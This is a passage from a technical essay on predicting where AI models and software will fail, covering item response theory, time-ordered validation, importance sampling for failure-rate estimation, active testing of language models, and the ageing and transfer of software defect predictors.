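P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the person or model and β is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. In the imaginary coding agent above, θ − β is about 2.2 for easy tasks and −2.2 for hard ones. Suppose an update raises θ by 1. Success on hard tasks goes from 10% to 23%, and on easy tasks from 90% to 96%. The hard tasks are still the riskier ones.

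In this statistical model, the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) are e^β · e^−θ, where the first factor depends on the question and the second on the AI model. When failures are rare, the odds nearly equal the probability of failure, so that probability is approximately the product g(x) · h(v) that Uesato and colleagues describe. When failure probabilities have this form, an outdated predictor still chooses the right tests.

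Real models also have weaknesses of their own. One can add a term for these:

log-odds of failure = β(x) − θ(v) + δ(x, v),

where δ is positive if version v does worse on input x than its general ability would suggest. This leads to a hypothesis. An update changes θ and many of the δs but leaves β alone, so what a predictor has learned about shared difficulty should survive the update, and what it has learned about the weaknesses of one version should not. If that is right, a predictor that does no better than a difficulty score may be the one that lasts longest, while one with real knowledge of the target needs replacing sooner. The direct test is whether a predictor fitted to the old version adds anything to shared difficulty on the new one.

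There is good evidence that different models have difficulty with many of the same tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two open models that had each tried 500 software repairs ten times, and the models' success rates on the repairs had a correlation of 0.863. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a predictor trained on the records of several models was 2 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on the target model's own record, when neither was given the answer. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions from two separate groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging over 500 models removes the peculiarities of any one of them, and because the thousand models came from only 50 combinations of model family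 and size, so many models in each group were closely related to models in the other.

The Rasch model is too simple for safety tests because it assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted models of this type to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and the data contradicted that assumption on all eight. They therefore gave each question a second parameter, a, for how sharply it separates models, and replaced θ − β with a(θ − β). Within every benchmark, a varied by a factor of about ten.

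With this second parameter, a general improvement can change how the inputs rank by risk of failure, even if the model develops no new peculiar weakness. If θ rises from 0 to 2, success on a question with a = 0.5 and β = 0 rises from 50% to 73%. Success on a question with a = 2 and β = 1 rises from 12% to 88%, so the model is now more likely to fail the first question.

A single ability isn't enough either. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that merely look harmful. An update that makes a model stricter would reduce failures on the harmful requests and add failures on the harmless ones. Testers applying the hypothesis to safety should at least estimate difficulty separately for the two kinds of request.

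### Training only on the past

People usually test a predictor by cross-validation. They split the data at random, ignoring dates, then train on some parts and test on the rest. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, show how this goes wrong in cross-project prediction, where people train a predictor on bugs from one software project and use it to find bugs in another.

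Bangash and colleagues give an example with three releases of three different projects, from 2008, 2009 and 2010. There are six ways to train on one release and test on another, and three of them train on a later release than the one they test on. There are three ways to train on two releases and test on the third, and two of them include a training release that is later than the test release. Bangash and colleagues call this time travel, because nobody in 2008 could have trained a predictor on bugs from 2010.

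Suppose testers have a log of an AI model's failures covering versions 1 to 3, and use it to train and test a predictor. A random split puts some of version 3's failures in the training data and others in the test data, so it measures how well the predictor works when testers already have results from version 3. To find out how well it would have worked when version 3 was new, they should train it on failures from versions 1 and 2 and test it on those from version 3.

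Bangash and colleagues applied this rule to 14 open-source Java projects with releases from 1999 to 2009. They sorted the releases into six-month periods, trained on periods before a chosen date, skipped one period and tested on later ones. The skipped period gives people time to find and fix bugs in the training releases, since a bug nobody has found yet looks like correct code. They repeated this for many dates and five predictors.

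The F-scores (F1, as in the tests on figurative language) averaged between 0.34 and 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09 across the tests. One predictor fell from above 0.8 to about 0.35 when the date moved by half a year, so testing it at only one of those dates would have given a misleading picture of its accuracy. AUROC was much steadier, with standard deviations below 0.05, but it averaged only 0.55 to 0.64, so these predictors had little accuracy to lose.

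Time may not be the main reason for the swings. The share of Java classes (units of code) with bugs strongly affects F-scores, and it ranged from 4% in one release to 99% in another. When Bangash and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the classes had bugs, the F-scores still swung, and AUROC became unstable too. But balancing meant discarding data, which makes any result noisier. They also warn that they can't separate time from other causes, such as the kinds of projects in the data. They had no dates for the bug reports and fixes, so some time travel may have remained.

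Nor did random cross-validation inflate the results much. For one typical predictor it gave an average F-score of 0.388, against 0.368 with the dates in order, and the differences for the other predictors were also small. In this study, cross-validation mainly hid how much the scores varied. Testers should therefore report the score for each period as well as the average. (Whether a defect predictor gets worse as its training data age is a separate question, which a test at a single date can't answer.)

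A predictor can also use information from the future within a single run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published predictor that scores an agent's run when it is 25% complete, a point that can't be identified until the run ends. The predictor's AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark, but only 0.57 at a fixed step after about the same amount of work. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, so much of the predictor's apparent skill probably came from information about when the run would end.

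### Scoring at the budget the testers have

AUROC gives every pair of inputs the same weight, including pairs ranked too low to ever be tested. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 100 failures. Predictor C ranks 50 of the failures first and scatters the other 50 at random through the rest of the pool. Predictor D scatters all 100 at random through the top half. Both have an AUROC of about 0.75. The table shows how many failures testers can expect to find with each predictor.

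| Tests run | Random choice | Predictor C | Predictor D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 55 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

C is the better choice for testers who can run 100 tests, and D is better for those who can run 5,000. Testers can find out which predictor suits them by calculating each one's lift on past results, with the cut-off set at the number of tests they can run. They should also calculate the lift of the difficulty score from the first check at that cut-off, because a predictor may do better than the score overall but worse at the top of the ranking.

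Ties make AUROC even less informative. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes small language models that had to state their confidence as a number. Their AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, which is better than guessing, but the models gave nearly every answer the highest confidence. In the worst case, 97% of the scores were identical. A tester who can check only a fifth of the inputs could use such scores to choose 3% of all inputs, and would have to pick the other 17% at random.

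Inputs also differ in how much they cost to test, which AUROC does not account for. An agent task with a 60% risk of failure that costs $10 to run yields 0.06 expected failures per dollar, while one with a 20% risk that costs $1 yields 0.2. Testers with a fixed budget should score a predictor by the number of failures it helps them find within that budget.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this kind of accounting by replaying recorded runs under fixed token budgets, although they counted solved tasks instead of failures. They first ranked 500 tasks by another model's success rate divided by the number of tokens each task used. Following this ranking with a budget of 2 million tokens solved about 167 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn. Some of that gain came from knowing the token counts, which they calculated from the target model's own recorded runs. Testers would have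 to estimate these counts.

They also worked out how good a predictor would have to be to justify stopping a run after five steps. On one set of tasks, it needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early predictors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. On another set, even a perfect predictor did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and stopping runs early began to help only at 25 million.

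## Spending a test budget with the predictor

Testers can use a failure predictor for failure search, which means making the target model fail as soon as possible so that the developers have something to fix. They can also use it for risk estimation, which means estimating how often the model fails on ordinary inputs. These tasks call for different tests. Uesato and colleagues point out that if testers knew every input's exact chance of failure, the fastest search would run the single riskiest input repeatedly. That would soon produce a failure but reveal almost nothing about the overall failure rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding failures from estimating their rate.

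### Learning from weaker versions

A predictor needs failures to learn from, and a good model produces few. In the humanoid experiment by Uesato and colleagues, each episode began with a simulated humanoid in a random standing pose, and the humanoid failed if it fell over. After nearly 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting 100 falls would have taken about 11 million episodes, almost 40 times as many as the training took.

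Earlier in training the humanoid fell much more often, and the training logs had already recorded those falls. The team therefore trained a neural network on the last 200,000 training episodes to predict whether the humanoid would fall. Its inputs were the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the humanoid's movements.

Training the network on failures of earlier versions makes learning much faster if the chance of failure is roughly g(x) · h(v), where x is the pose and v is the version. Suppose an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, but in the same poses. A thousand episodes with the early version then give 100 times as many failures as a thousand with the final one, so the network learns g, which is all it needs to choose good tests, about 100 times faster.

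All this assumes that the versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the final version has weaknesses that no earlier version shared, the old failures can't reveal them.

### Searching for a failure

To choose a test, the team drew 10,000 random poses and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. If the humanoid stayed up, they drew another 10,000. For a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, they drew 1,000 random tracks at a time. They did this for five separately trained agents in each simulator. They compared the predictor with random testing and with replaying failures recorded during training, starting with the most recent.

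| How testers choose the next test | Median episodes to a failure, driving | Median episodes to a failure, humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |
| Replay of old failures | No better than random | 10,000 |
| Random | 1,000 | 110,000 |

In the humanoid case, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it. Drawing ten times as many poses for each test reduced the median number of episodes further, from 33 to 11, so the predictor was accurate even at the very top of its ranking.

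Replaying the cases an agent had failed on in training found new failures 11 times faster than random testing, but it took about 300 times as many episodes as the predictor. An agent can learn to handle those particular cases and still fail on similar ones. One of the five humanoids repeated none of its old failures, so the testers went through the whole list and then had to test at random. In driving, the car had trained on harder tracks than the test used, so fewer than 20 of its recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and it now drove all of those tracks safely.

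Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the search. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a classifier on failures from the agent's training. Their tool, INDAGO, changes inputs step by step to raise the predicted risk, rather than only picking the riskiest input from a random pool. It found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method, and the failures were more varied. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) made variety a second goal of the search, because many near-identical failures are little more useful to a developer than one.

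*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the predictor to one that learns from step-by-step training records how an episode unfolds. Given a new starting situation, it simulates several episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. This takes about a millisecond, while a real simulator run can take tens of seconds. In earlier comparisons, a search that started from recorded failures could return to them, so *DreamTest* counts only failures that weren't already in the training log. The table shows how many of these each method found in 50 tests, with ten predictors averaged together in the last three rows.

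| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.5 | 4 or fewer | Fewer than 1 |
| Simple classifier, riskiest inputs from a pool | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamTest, riskiest inputs from a pool | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest, best search method | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

Step-by-step search helped a lot in parking but hurt in driving. One such search in driving, using DreamTest, produced an average of 36.8 failures per 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact copies of recorded failures. Some of INDAGO's 50% advantage may have come from the same kind of repetition.

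Xu and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether versions fail in related ways. They reran thousands of the logged situations with the finished agents, and the outcome changed in 2.0% of cases in parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% in driving. These percentages are low because most situations were passes both times, but roughly 60% of the recorded failures in parking and for the humanoid, and nearly 40% in driving, had become passes. DreamTest had learned from the old outcomes but predicted the new ones almost as well. Its AUROC fell by 0.015 in parking and by less than 0.005 in the other two simulators.

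So a list of old failures goes out of date faster than a predictor trained on them. Some outcomes probably changed by chance, since an agent can fall in one trial and stay up in the next from the same pose. A predictor averages over many such cases. But the old and new outcomes came from a single training run, where the agent changes much less than it would with a patch or a new model. Failures were also fairly common, at 1.4% to 12.8% of the situations the researchers reran, so these experiments don't show how well the newer methods find failures as rare as one in 110,000.

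### Estimating the failure rate

For risk estimation, testers can't simply count failures, because they test risky inputs more often than users send them. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be how often an input x occurs in ordinary use, and q(x) how often testers choose it. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If testers run an input ten times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, a failure on it counts as a tenth. After n tests,

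estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ c · p(x)/q(x), summed over the tests,

where c is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if testers repeated the whole exercise many times.

A single exercise can still be far off. How far depends on the variance, the average squared error of an unbiased estimate. For one test, it is

variance = Σ p(x)² · f(x)/q(x) − (overall failure rate)², summed over all inputs,

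where f(x) is the chance of failure on x. The sum arises because testers see a failure on x with probability q(x) · f(x), and its squared weight is p(x)²/q(x)².

Testers control only q. Giving x slightly more tests reduces the sum at a rate of p(x)² · f(x)/q(x)². At the best allocation this rate is the same for every input, since otherwise testers could do better by moving tests from one input to another, so q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). If two inputs are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to fail, the one more likely to fail should get only ten times as many tests, whereas in failure search it would get all of them.

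Uesato and colleagues do this by drawing ordinary inputs and accepting each one for testing with probability √f(x), using the predictor's score for f(x). They accept an input with a score of 0.04 one time in five, and an input with a score of 0.0001 one time in 100. If every score is too high by the same factor, the accepted inputs still have the same mix and the estimate doesn't change. Testers who suspect that the scores are off by varying factors can replace the square root with another power, higher if the scores are too high and lower if they are too low.

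The team measured how many episodes they needed for a 95% chance that the estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate, which they knew from millions of random episodes, more than most testers could run. The predictor reduced this number from 11,000 to 750 in driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions in failure search, because a search can stop at one failure of any kind, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure that makes up much of the total.

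Even the smaller savings can change which version a developer releases. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so testers could not tell which of those was the most reliable. Using the predictor, the team chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have led them to choose. Taking the last version would have been a mistake, because reliability went up and down during training.

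### Two groups of inputs, before and after an update

Suppose a predictor flags 10% of a model's ordinary traffic. The model fails on 5% of flagged inputs and 0.1% of unflagged ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%. The lift is 5/0.59, or 8.5. The square-root rule divides the tests as follows.

| Group | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Share × √rate | Share of tests | Weight of a failure |
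|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 5% | 0.0224 | 44% | 0.10/0.44 = 0.23 |
| Unflagged | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0285 | 56% | 0.90/0.56 = 1.61 |

Of 1,000 tests, 440 go to flagged inputs and produce about 22 failures. The other 560 produce about 0.56. The raw failure rate in testing is therefore 2.3%, nearly four times the true rate. Weighting the failures corrects this, giving 22 × 0.227 + 0.56 × 1.607 = 5.9 per 1,000, or 0.59%.

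The variance formula shows how much the predictor saves. With this allocation, the variance per test is

0.10² × 0.05/0.44 + 0.90² × 0.001/0.56 − 0.0059² = 0.00255.

With random testing, the variance per test is 0.0059 × (1 − 0.0059) = 0.00587. This is 2.3 times the first figure, so random testing needs 2.3 times as many tests for an equally precise estimate.

Now the developers update the model. Flagged inputs then fail only 0.5% of the time, and unflagged ones 0.3%. The testers don't know this yet, so they keep the same predictor and 44% allocation. The last two rows of the table give the number of tests needed for a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) equal to a fifth of the true failure rate.

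| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, flagged inputs | 5% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate, unflagged inputs | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.59% | 0.32% |
| Lift | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| Average tests to find a failure, flagged inputs only | 20 | 200 |
| Average tests to find a failure, random | 169 | 313 |
| Tests for the estimate, 44% flagged | 1,800 | 10,800 |
| Tests for the estimate, random | 4,200 | 7,800 |

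Since the update, the failure rate among flagged inputs has fallen tenfold, but the rate among unflagged inputs has tripled, so the overall rate has fallen by less than half. A developer who looks only at flagged inputs will wrongly think the model is ten times safer. Flagged inputs now account for 16% of all failures, down from 85% before the update.

Searching for failures is now ten times slower, although testing flagged inputs still finds them faster than random testing does. Estimation has worsened more, and the old allocation now needs 1.4 times as many tests as random sampling. It puts too few tests on the unflagged inputs, where most failures now happen and each failure has a large weight. Testers wouldn't notice this problem by counting failures, because the old allocation still finds slightly more than random testing does (3.9 per 1,000 tests against 3.2).

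If the testers updated the allocation for the new failure rates, the square-root rule would put about 13% of tests on flagged inputs, and they would need only about 1% fewer tests for the estimate than with random sampling. To save more than that, they need a new predictor.

### When the scores are wrong

The estimate in the example gets noisier after the update, but it stays unbiased. Its weights depend on how often testers choose an input and how often it occurs in traffic, and the testers know the first of these exactly, whatever has happened to the model. (They have to measure the second. If the mix of traffic changes and they keep using the old shares, the estimate will be biased.)

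This protection disappears for any input the predictor scores zero. Testers never run those inputs, so failures on them can't enter the estimate. Suppose the predictor in the example had scored every unflagged input zero. Before the update, the estimate would have averaged 0.50% instead of 0.59%, a tolerable error. After the update, it would have averaged 0.05% instead of 0.32%, and nothing in the results would have suggested a problem.

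Scores close to zero also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose testers run 1,000 tests after the update and only about ten are on unflagged inputs, so each failure on an unflagged input has a weight of 90. The testers have a 97% chance of seeing no such failure, in which case their estimate will be around 0.05%. If they see one, the estimate jumps to about 9%. The average over many repetitions would be right, but almost every estimate would be either about six times too low or 28 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same danger when a sampling method makes failures more frequent overall but neglects some of the ways they can happen.

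Testers can limit the damage by drawing some inputs at random from ordinary traffic. If these inputs make up a share λ of the tests, no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the weight of 90 in the example falls to about 9, and about 99 of the 1,000 tests go to unflagged inputs instead of ten. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to limit how much the result depends on the predictor. The ordinary inputs can also serve as a control sample, which helps testers notice when the predictor has gone out of date.

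Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor and using the random result if it includes several failures. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone. Their predictors overestimated risk, which already gave some protection against missing failures. For the humanoid, they also used a network that gives higher scores to poses unlike any it has seen, but a new weakness in a familiar kind of pose would still get a low score.

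### Savings on language models

Researchers often use one language model to choose the questions for testing another. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) did this for text classification, where the main cost is paying people to provide the correct labels. The helper model was given a few labelled examples and then picked questions where it predicted a large error. A helper with 7 billion parameters worked for testing a model with 70 billion, and older Llama models worked for testing a newer Gemma model. The squared error of the resulting performance estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling.

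The method did badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model chose film-review questions to test itself on. Most of the reviews on which it made the largest errors were mislabelled, and the method worked well again once the researchers removed them. A predictor used to find failures will also find mistakes in the answer key, so testers should check some of the surprising failures by hand before counting them.

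Weighting can fail for the reason the two-group example suggests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to models that write out their answers, and the adapted method did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. The helper was sometimes confident about questions on which the target was unsure. Testers rarely chose those questions, so the few they chose had very large weights. A better measure of the helper's uncertainty didn't solve the problem.

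Their alternative is to sort the questions into five groups by how much the helper's answers vary, and then to sample at random within each group. A group of N questions gets tests in proportion to

N · (√(s(1 − s)) + 0.75),

where s is the average share of the helper's answers that agree with its most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so a question in the most heavily tested group is at most 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times as likely to be chosen as one in the least tested group. This makes only light use of the predictor. It can't go badly wrong when the helper and the target disagree, but it also can't save much. The average saving was 22.9% of the labels. On one benchmark, even an ideal division of tests among the five groups would have done barely better.

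A predictor can save more tests when failures are rare and concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 81% of one model's failures occurred when the area was 35. The researchers learned which values to test from the target model's own failures over ten rounds of sampling, so they didn't depend on an older version of the model.

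With a tenth of the tests drawn at random, their best result was a 156-fold saving. The other 16 combinations of model and problem gave savings from none to 17-fold. They counted a failure only when most of several answers were wrong, which removes much of the chance variation in single answers. The 156-fold saving came with 16 answers per question, and the same model and problem gave almost no saving with four. They also left out combinations with too few failures to measure, though testers most need a more efficient method for these.

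The methods above choose which questions to ask, but a language model can also give a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts at the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate such probabilities by sampling answers from less safe variants of the target and weighting them. This is similar to learning from weaker versions, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the target directly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the target, but spend more of the budget continuing the partial answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. With both methods, each estimate applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, with no attempt to trick the model, could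 change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so testers still have to decide which prompts to test.

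## What software defect prediction found about ageing and transfer

A predictor that no longer fits its target can waste more of testers' effort than it saves, so they need to know how soon a predictor will stop fitting. They may also want to borrow a predictor when their own target is too new to have a record of failures. Software engineers have studied both problems for years because version control systems and bug trackers keep a dated record of what people changed and what broke. In the best-known early results, predictors seemed to lose much of their accuracy within a year, and they hardly ever worked on another project. Both results look less severe when one examines how the researchers measured success.

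### Three months at a time

In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, McIntosh and Kamei (2018) studied defect predictors that score individual code changes. They used 37,524 changes recorded from 2011 to 2014 in two fast-moving projects, Qt (a toolkit for building applications) and OpenStack (software for running cloud data centres).

They divided each project's history into three-month periods, then repeated the analysis with six-month periods. For each period, they fitted one logistic regression to that period's changes and another to all changes up to that point, then tested each model on every later period. The models used six families of features: the size of a change (lines added and deleted), its diffusion (how many files, directories and subsystems it touches), the history of those files, the author's experience, the reviewers' experience, and review activity, such as the number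 of comments and revisions.

They used the Brier score as well as AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a change that introduced a bug and 0 for a clean one. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Both measures got considerably worse within a year of training. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) repeated part of the study in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* and reported that AUROC had fallen by 0.03 to 0.34 in the original for predictors fitted to a single period. Training on the whole history didn't make a predictor last longer. The importance of each family also rose and fell between periods, although size was usually the most important.

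McIntosh and Kamei therefore advise developers to retrain their models on data from the last three months. They recommend at least six months of data for managers who want to know what causes bugs in order to plan improvements. A longer record makes the estimated importance of each feature depend less on one unusual period.

### Wrong labels in the bug records

All these figures depend on knowing which changes introduced bugs, and developers rarely record that. Researchers usually reconstruct it with an algorithm called SZZ, named after the initials of its three inventors. SZZ starts from a change that fixed a reported bug, finds the lines that the fix altered, and marks the most recent earlier change to those lines as the source of the bug.

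SZZ works if a line was faulty from the start and someone later corrected it. But sometimes the line was correct at first and stopped working because an outside library changed. SZZ then wrongly labels the change that added the line as the source of the bug. It also mislabels changes when the "bug report" was really a request to tidy the code.

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues checked 1,880 OpenStack reports by hand to see how often this happens. Only 1,120 described bugs caused by the project's own code changes. Another 548 (29.1%) described things other than product bugs, such as typos in comments or faults in test files. The remaining 212 (11.3%) described real bugs with outside causes, such as a new requirement or a changed library. So about 40% of the reports had no bug-introducing change for SZZ to find.

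The researchers then removed the labels that came from the 212 bugs with outside causes and repeated the ageing study. AUROC differed from the original results by up to 16 points and was mostly higher. The predictors still lost 8 to 19 points of accuracy after a year.

It's hard to say how much of the 16-point improvement is real, because removing labels also changes the answers used to score each predictor. Some of the study's other figures are hard to reconcile with an improvement of that size. Compared with data containing only the 1,120 bugs from code changes, adding one kind of wrong label mostly lowered AUROC, by up to 4 points. Adding both kinds raised it by up to 15 points, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The loss after a year is a more reliable finding, since it appears with both the original and the corrected labels.

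### How much of the loss is due to age

The loss of 8 to 19 points is the difference between a predictor's score on the changes it learned from and its score on changes made a year later. Almost any predictor does worse on new data, even the next day's, because it has partly memorized quirks of its training data. Comparing an old predictor with a newly trained one on the same new changes would separate ageing from this effect.

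Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues published the AUROC for every combination of training and test period, so readers can make this comparison. The table uses the predictors fitted to a single three-month period of OpenStack.

| Test period | Predictor trained one period earlier | Predictor trained four periods earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
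| 7 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The predictor trained on period 3, for example, scored 0.80 on its own training data, 0.73 in the next period and 0.69 a year on. Retraining would have recovered only 2 points of that 11-point drop, because a newly trained predictor scored 0.71 at that time.

The two large differences occurred with predictors trained on the first six months of the records. The project may have been changing faster then, or those months may have contained too few bugs to learn from. For predictors trained on later records, being nine months older made very little difference.

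Period 8 was hard for every predictor, including the newest. The predictor trained on period 4 scored 0.73 in period 7, 0.66 in period 8 and 0.71 in period 9. Someone who followed only that predictor could easily have concluded from its period 8 score that it had gone out of date.

Calibration was worst for the predictor trained on period 2. By period 9 its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time, although its AUROC was still 0.60. The predictor trained on period 5 had a Brier score of 0.17 in period 9, the same as a newly trained one.

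### Slower projects

Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (*Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, 2021) first reproduced the original result on Qt and OpenStack. They then looked for it in 218,342 changes to four older projects: the Eclipse Platform and Eclipse's Java tools (both for programmers), the Mozilla software behind the Firefox browser, and the PostgreSQL database. When they divided the changes into six-month periods, they found no clear difference between predictors trained on old and new data, except that those trained on the first period did worse.

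Jahanshahi and colleagues used random forests where the original study used logistic regression, but switching to logistic regression did not change their conclusion. The difference in results therefore seems to come from the projects. They point out that their four projects, unlike Qt and OpenStack, were not evolving rapidly.

Even so, "no clear difference" does not rule out a small one. On Eclipse's Java tools, a predictor trained on period 2 had an AUROC of 0.69 in period 7, against 0.73 for one trained on period 6. That loss of 4 points over two extra years is close to the slow ageing in OpenStack after its first six months, so the two studies' data partly agree even though their conclusions are opposite.

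Shrikanth and colleagues argued in 2021 that a project's earliest data are enough to train a predictor. The OpenStack results contradict this, at least if "earliest" means the first three months, because a predictor trained on those months scored 0.64 in period 9 while a fresh one scored 0.74. The results from the four slower projects conflict less with the claim. Data from their first half-year were also poor training data, but data from soon afterwards worked almost as well as recent data. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, cite a study of five open-source projects that also found ageing, and another in which updating the predictor helped on most of seven projects but not all.

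Whether old data are worth keeping also depends on the project. On the four slower projects, training on the entire past gave an AUROC 1 to 2 points higher than training on the latest half-year. On Qt and OpenStack, recent data did better. On the Brier score, training on the entire past was better for two of the slower projects and worse for the other two.

Jahanshahi and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses a smaller share of the changes from older periods. With five past periods, for example, it uses all the changes from the latest, 80% from the one before, 60% from the one before that, and so on. This gave the best Brier scores but made little difference to AUROC.

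### Why the weights can shift while the ranking holds

Jahanshahi and colleagues confirmed that the importance of the features keeps changing, even in projects where accuracy held steady. That seems odd, because a predictor with the wrong weights should make worse predictions.

The relabelled OpenStack data suggest an explanation, which is that a predictor can get much the same information from size or diffusion, because a change that adds many lines usually touches many files too. Size accounted for 49% of the predictor's explanatory power in period 5 and only 20% in period 8, while diffusion rose from almost nothing to 39%. Yet the predictor trained on period 5, which made almost no use of diffusion, scored 0.67 in period 8, just below the 0.68 of the most recently trained predictor.

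A feature's importance also depends on how much it varies. If nearly all the code changes in one period are small, size can't explain much of the difference in risk between them, even if large changes are as risky as ever. That would be an input shift, and the relationship the predictor learned between size and risk would still hold.

So unstable weights are weak evidence that a predictor needs replacing. The instability matters more to a manager who treats the weights as causes and, for example, orders longer reviews because the review features had a high weight last quarter. McIntosh and Kamei had also wondered whether developers' expertise would become more important as systems grow more complex. In the relabelled OpenStack data, the author's experience accounted for at most 2% of the explanatory power in any period.

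### Bugs that nobody has found yet

A code change counts as clean until somebody finds a bug in it, and some bugs stay hidden for years. Researchers call this delay in labelling "verification latency". *IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to handle it. Each new change waits in a queue until someone traces a bug to it or a fixed period runs out. If the period runs out first, the predictor learns from the change as clean. If a bug turns up later, the change is relabelled as buggy.

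For a given waiting time, the predictor therefore learns a product:

P(labelled buggy | x) = P(buggy | x) · P(someone finds the bug in time | x).

If the second factor is the same for all changes, the predictor underestimates the risks but can still rank the changes correctly.

But some bugs are easier to notice than others. Suppose 500 of a project's 1,000 changes affect the screens that users see, and 40 of these contain bugs. The other 500 affect the encryption code, and 60 of those contain bugs. Users notice a broken button quickly, so people find 90% of the screen bugs in time but only 20% of the encryption bugs.

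| Kind of change | Number | With a bug | Labelled buggy in time | True risk | Learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 500 | 40 | 36 | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Encryption | 500 | 60 | 12 | 12.0% | 2.4% |

The predictor now rates the screens as three times as risky as the encryption code, although the screens are safer. Reviewers who follow it will look at the encryption code less, so its bugs may take even longer to find.

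Label delay makes the advice to retrain on the last three months harder to follow. The newest changes are the most similar to the next ones, but there has been the least time to find their bugs. Waiting longer makes the labels more reliable, but the labelled changes are then older. A time-ordered test must also use only the training labels available at the time, and Sahar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ignoring the delay can give false estimates of performance.

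### Borrowing a predictor from another project

A new project has no bug records, so its developers may want to use a predictor from an established project. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Cross-project defect prediction*, tested how well this works. They collected data on 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, SQL Server and several parts of Windows, and ran 622 predictions, training on one dataset and testing on another each time.

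Zimmermann and his colleagues counted a prediction as successful only if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. According to his slides on the study, 21 predictions succeeded, or 3.4%.

That bar was high even for prediction within a project. The same slides list six predictors from an earlier Microsoft study as evidence that such prediction works fairly well, but only two of the six exceed 0.75 on both precision and recall. For example, the one that uses test coverage has a precision of 84% but a recall of 54%. So part of the 96.6% failure rate reflects the difficulty of defect prediction in general, and the rest comes from borrowing a predictor from another project.

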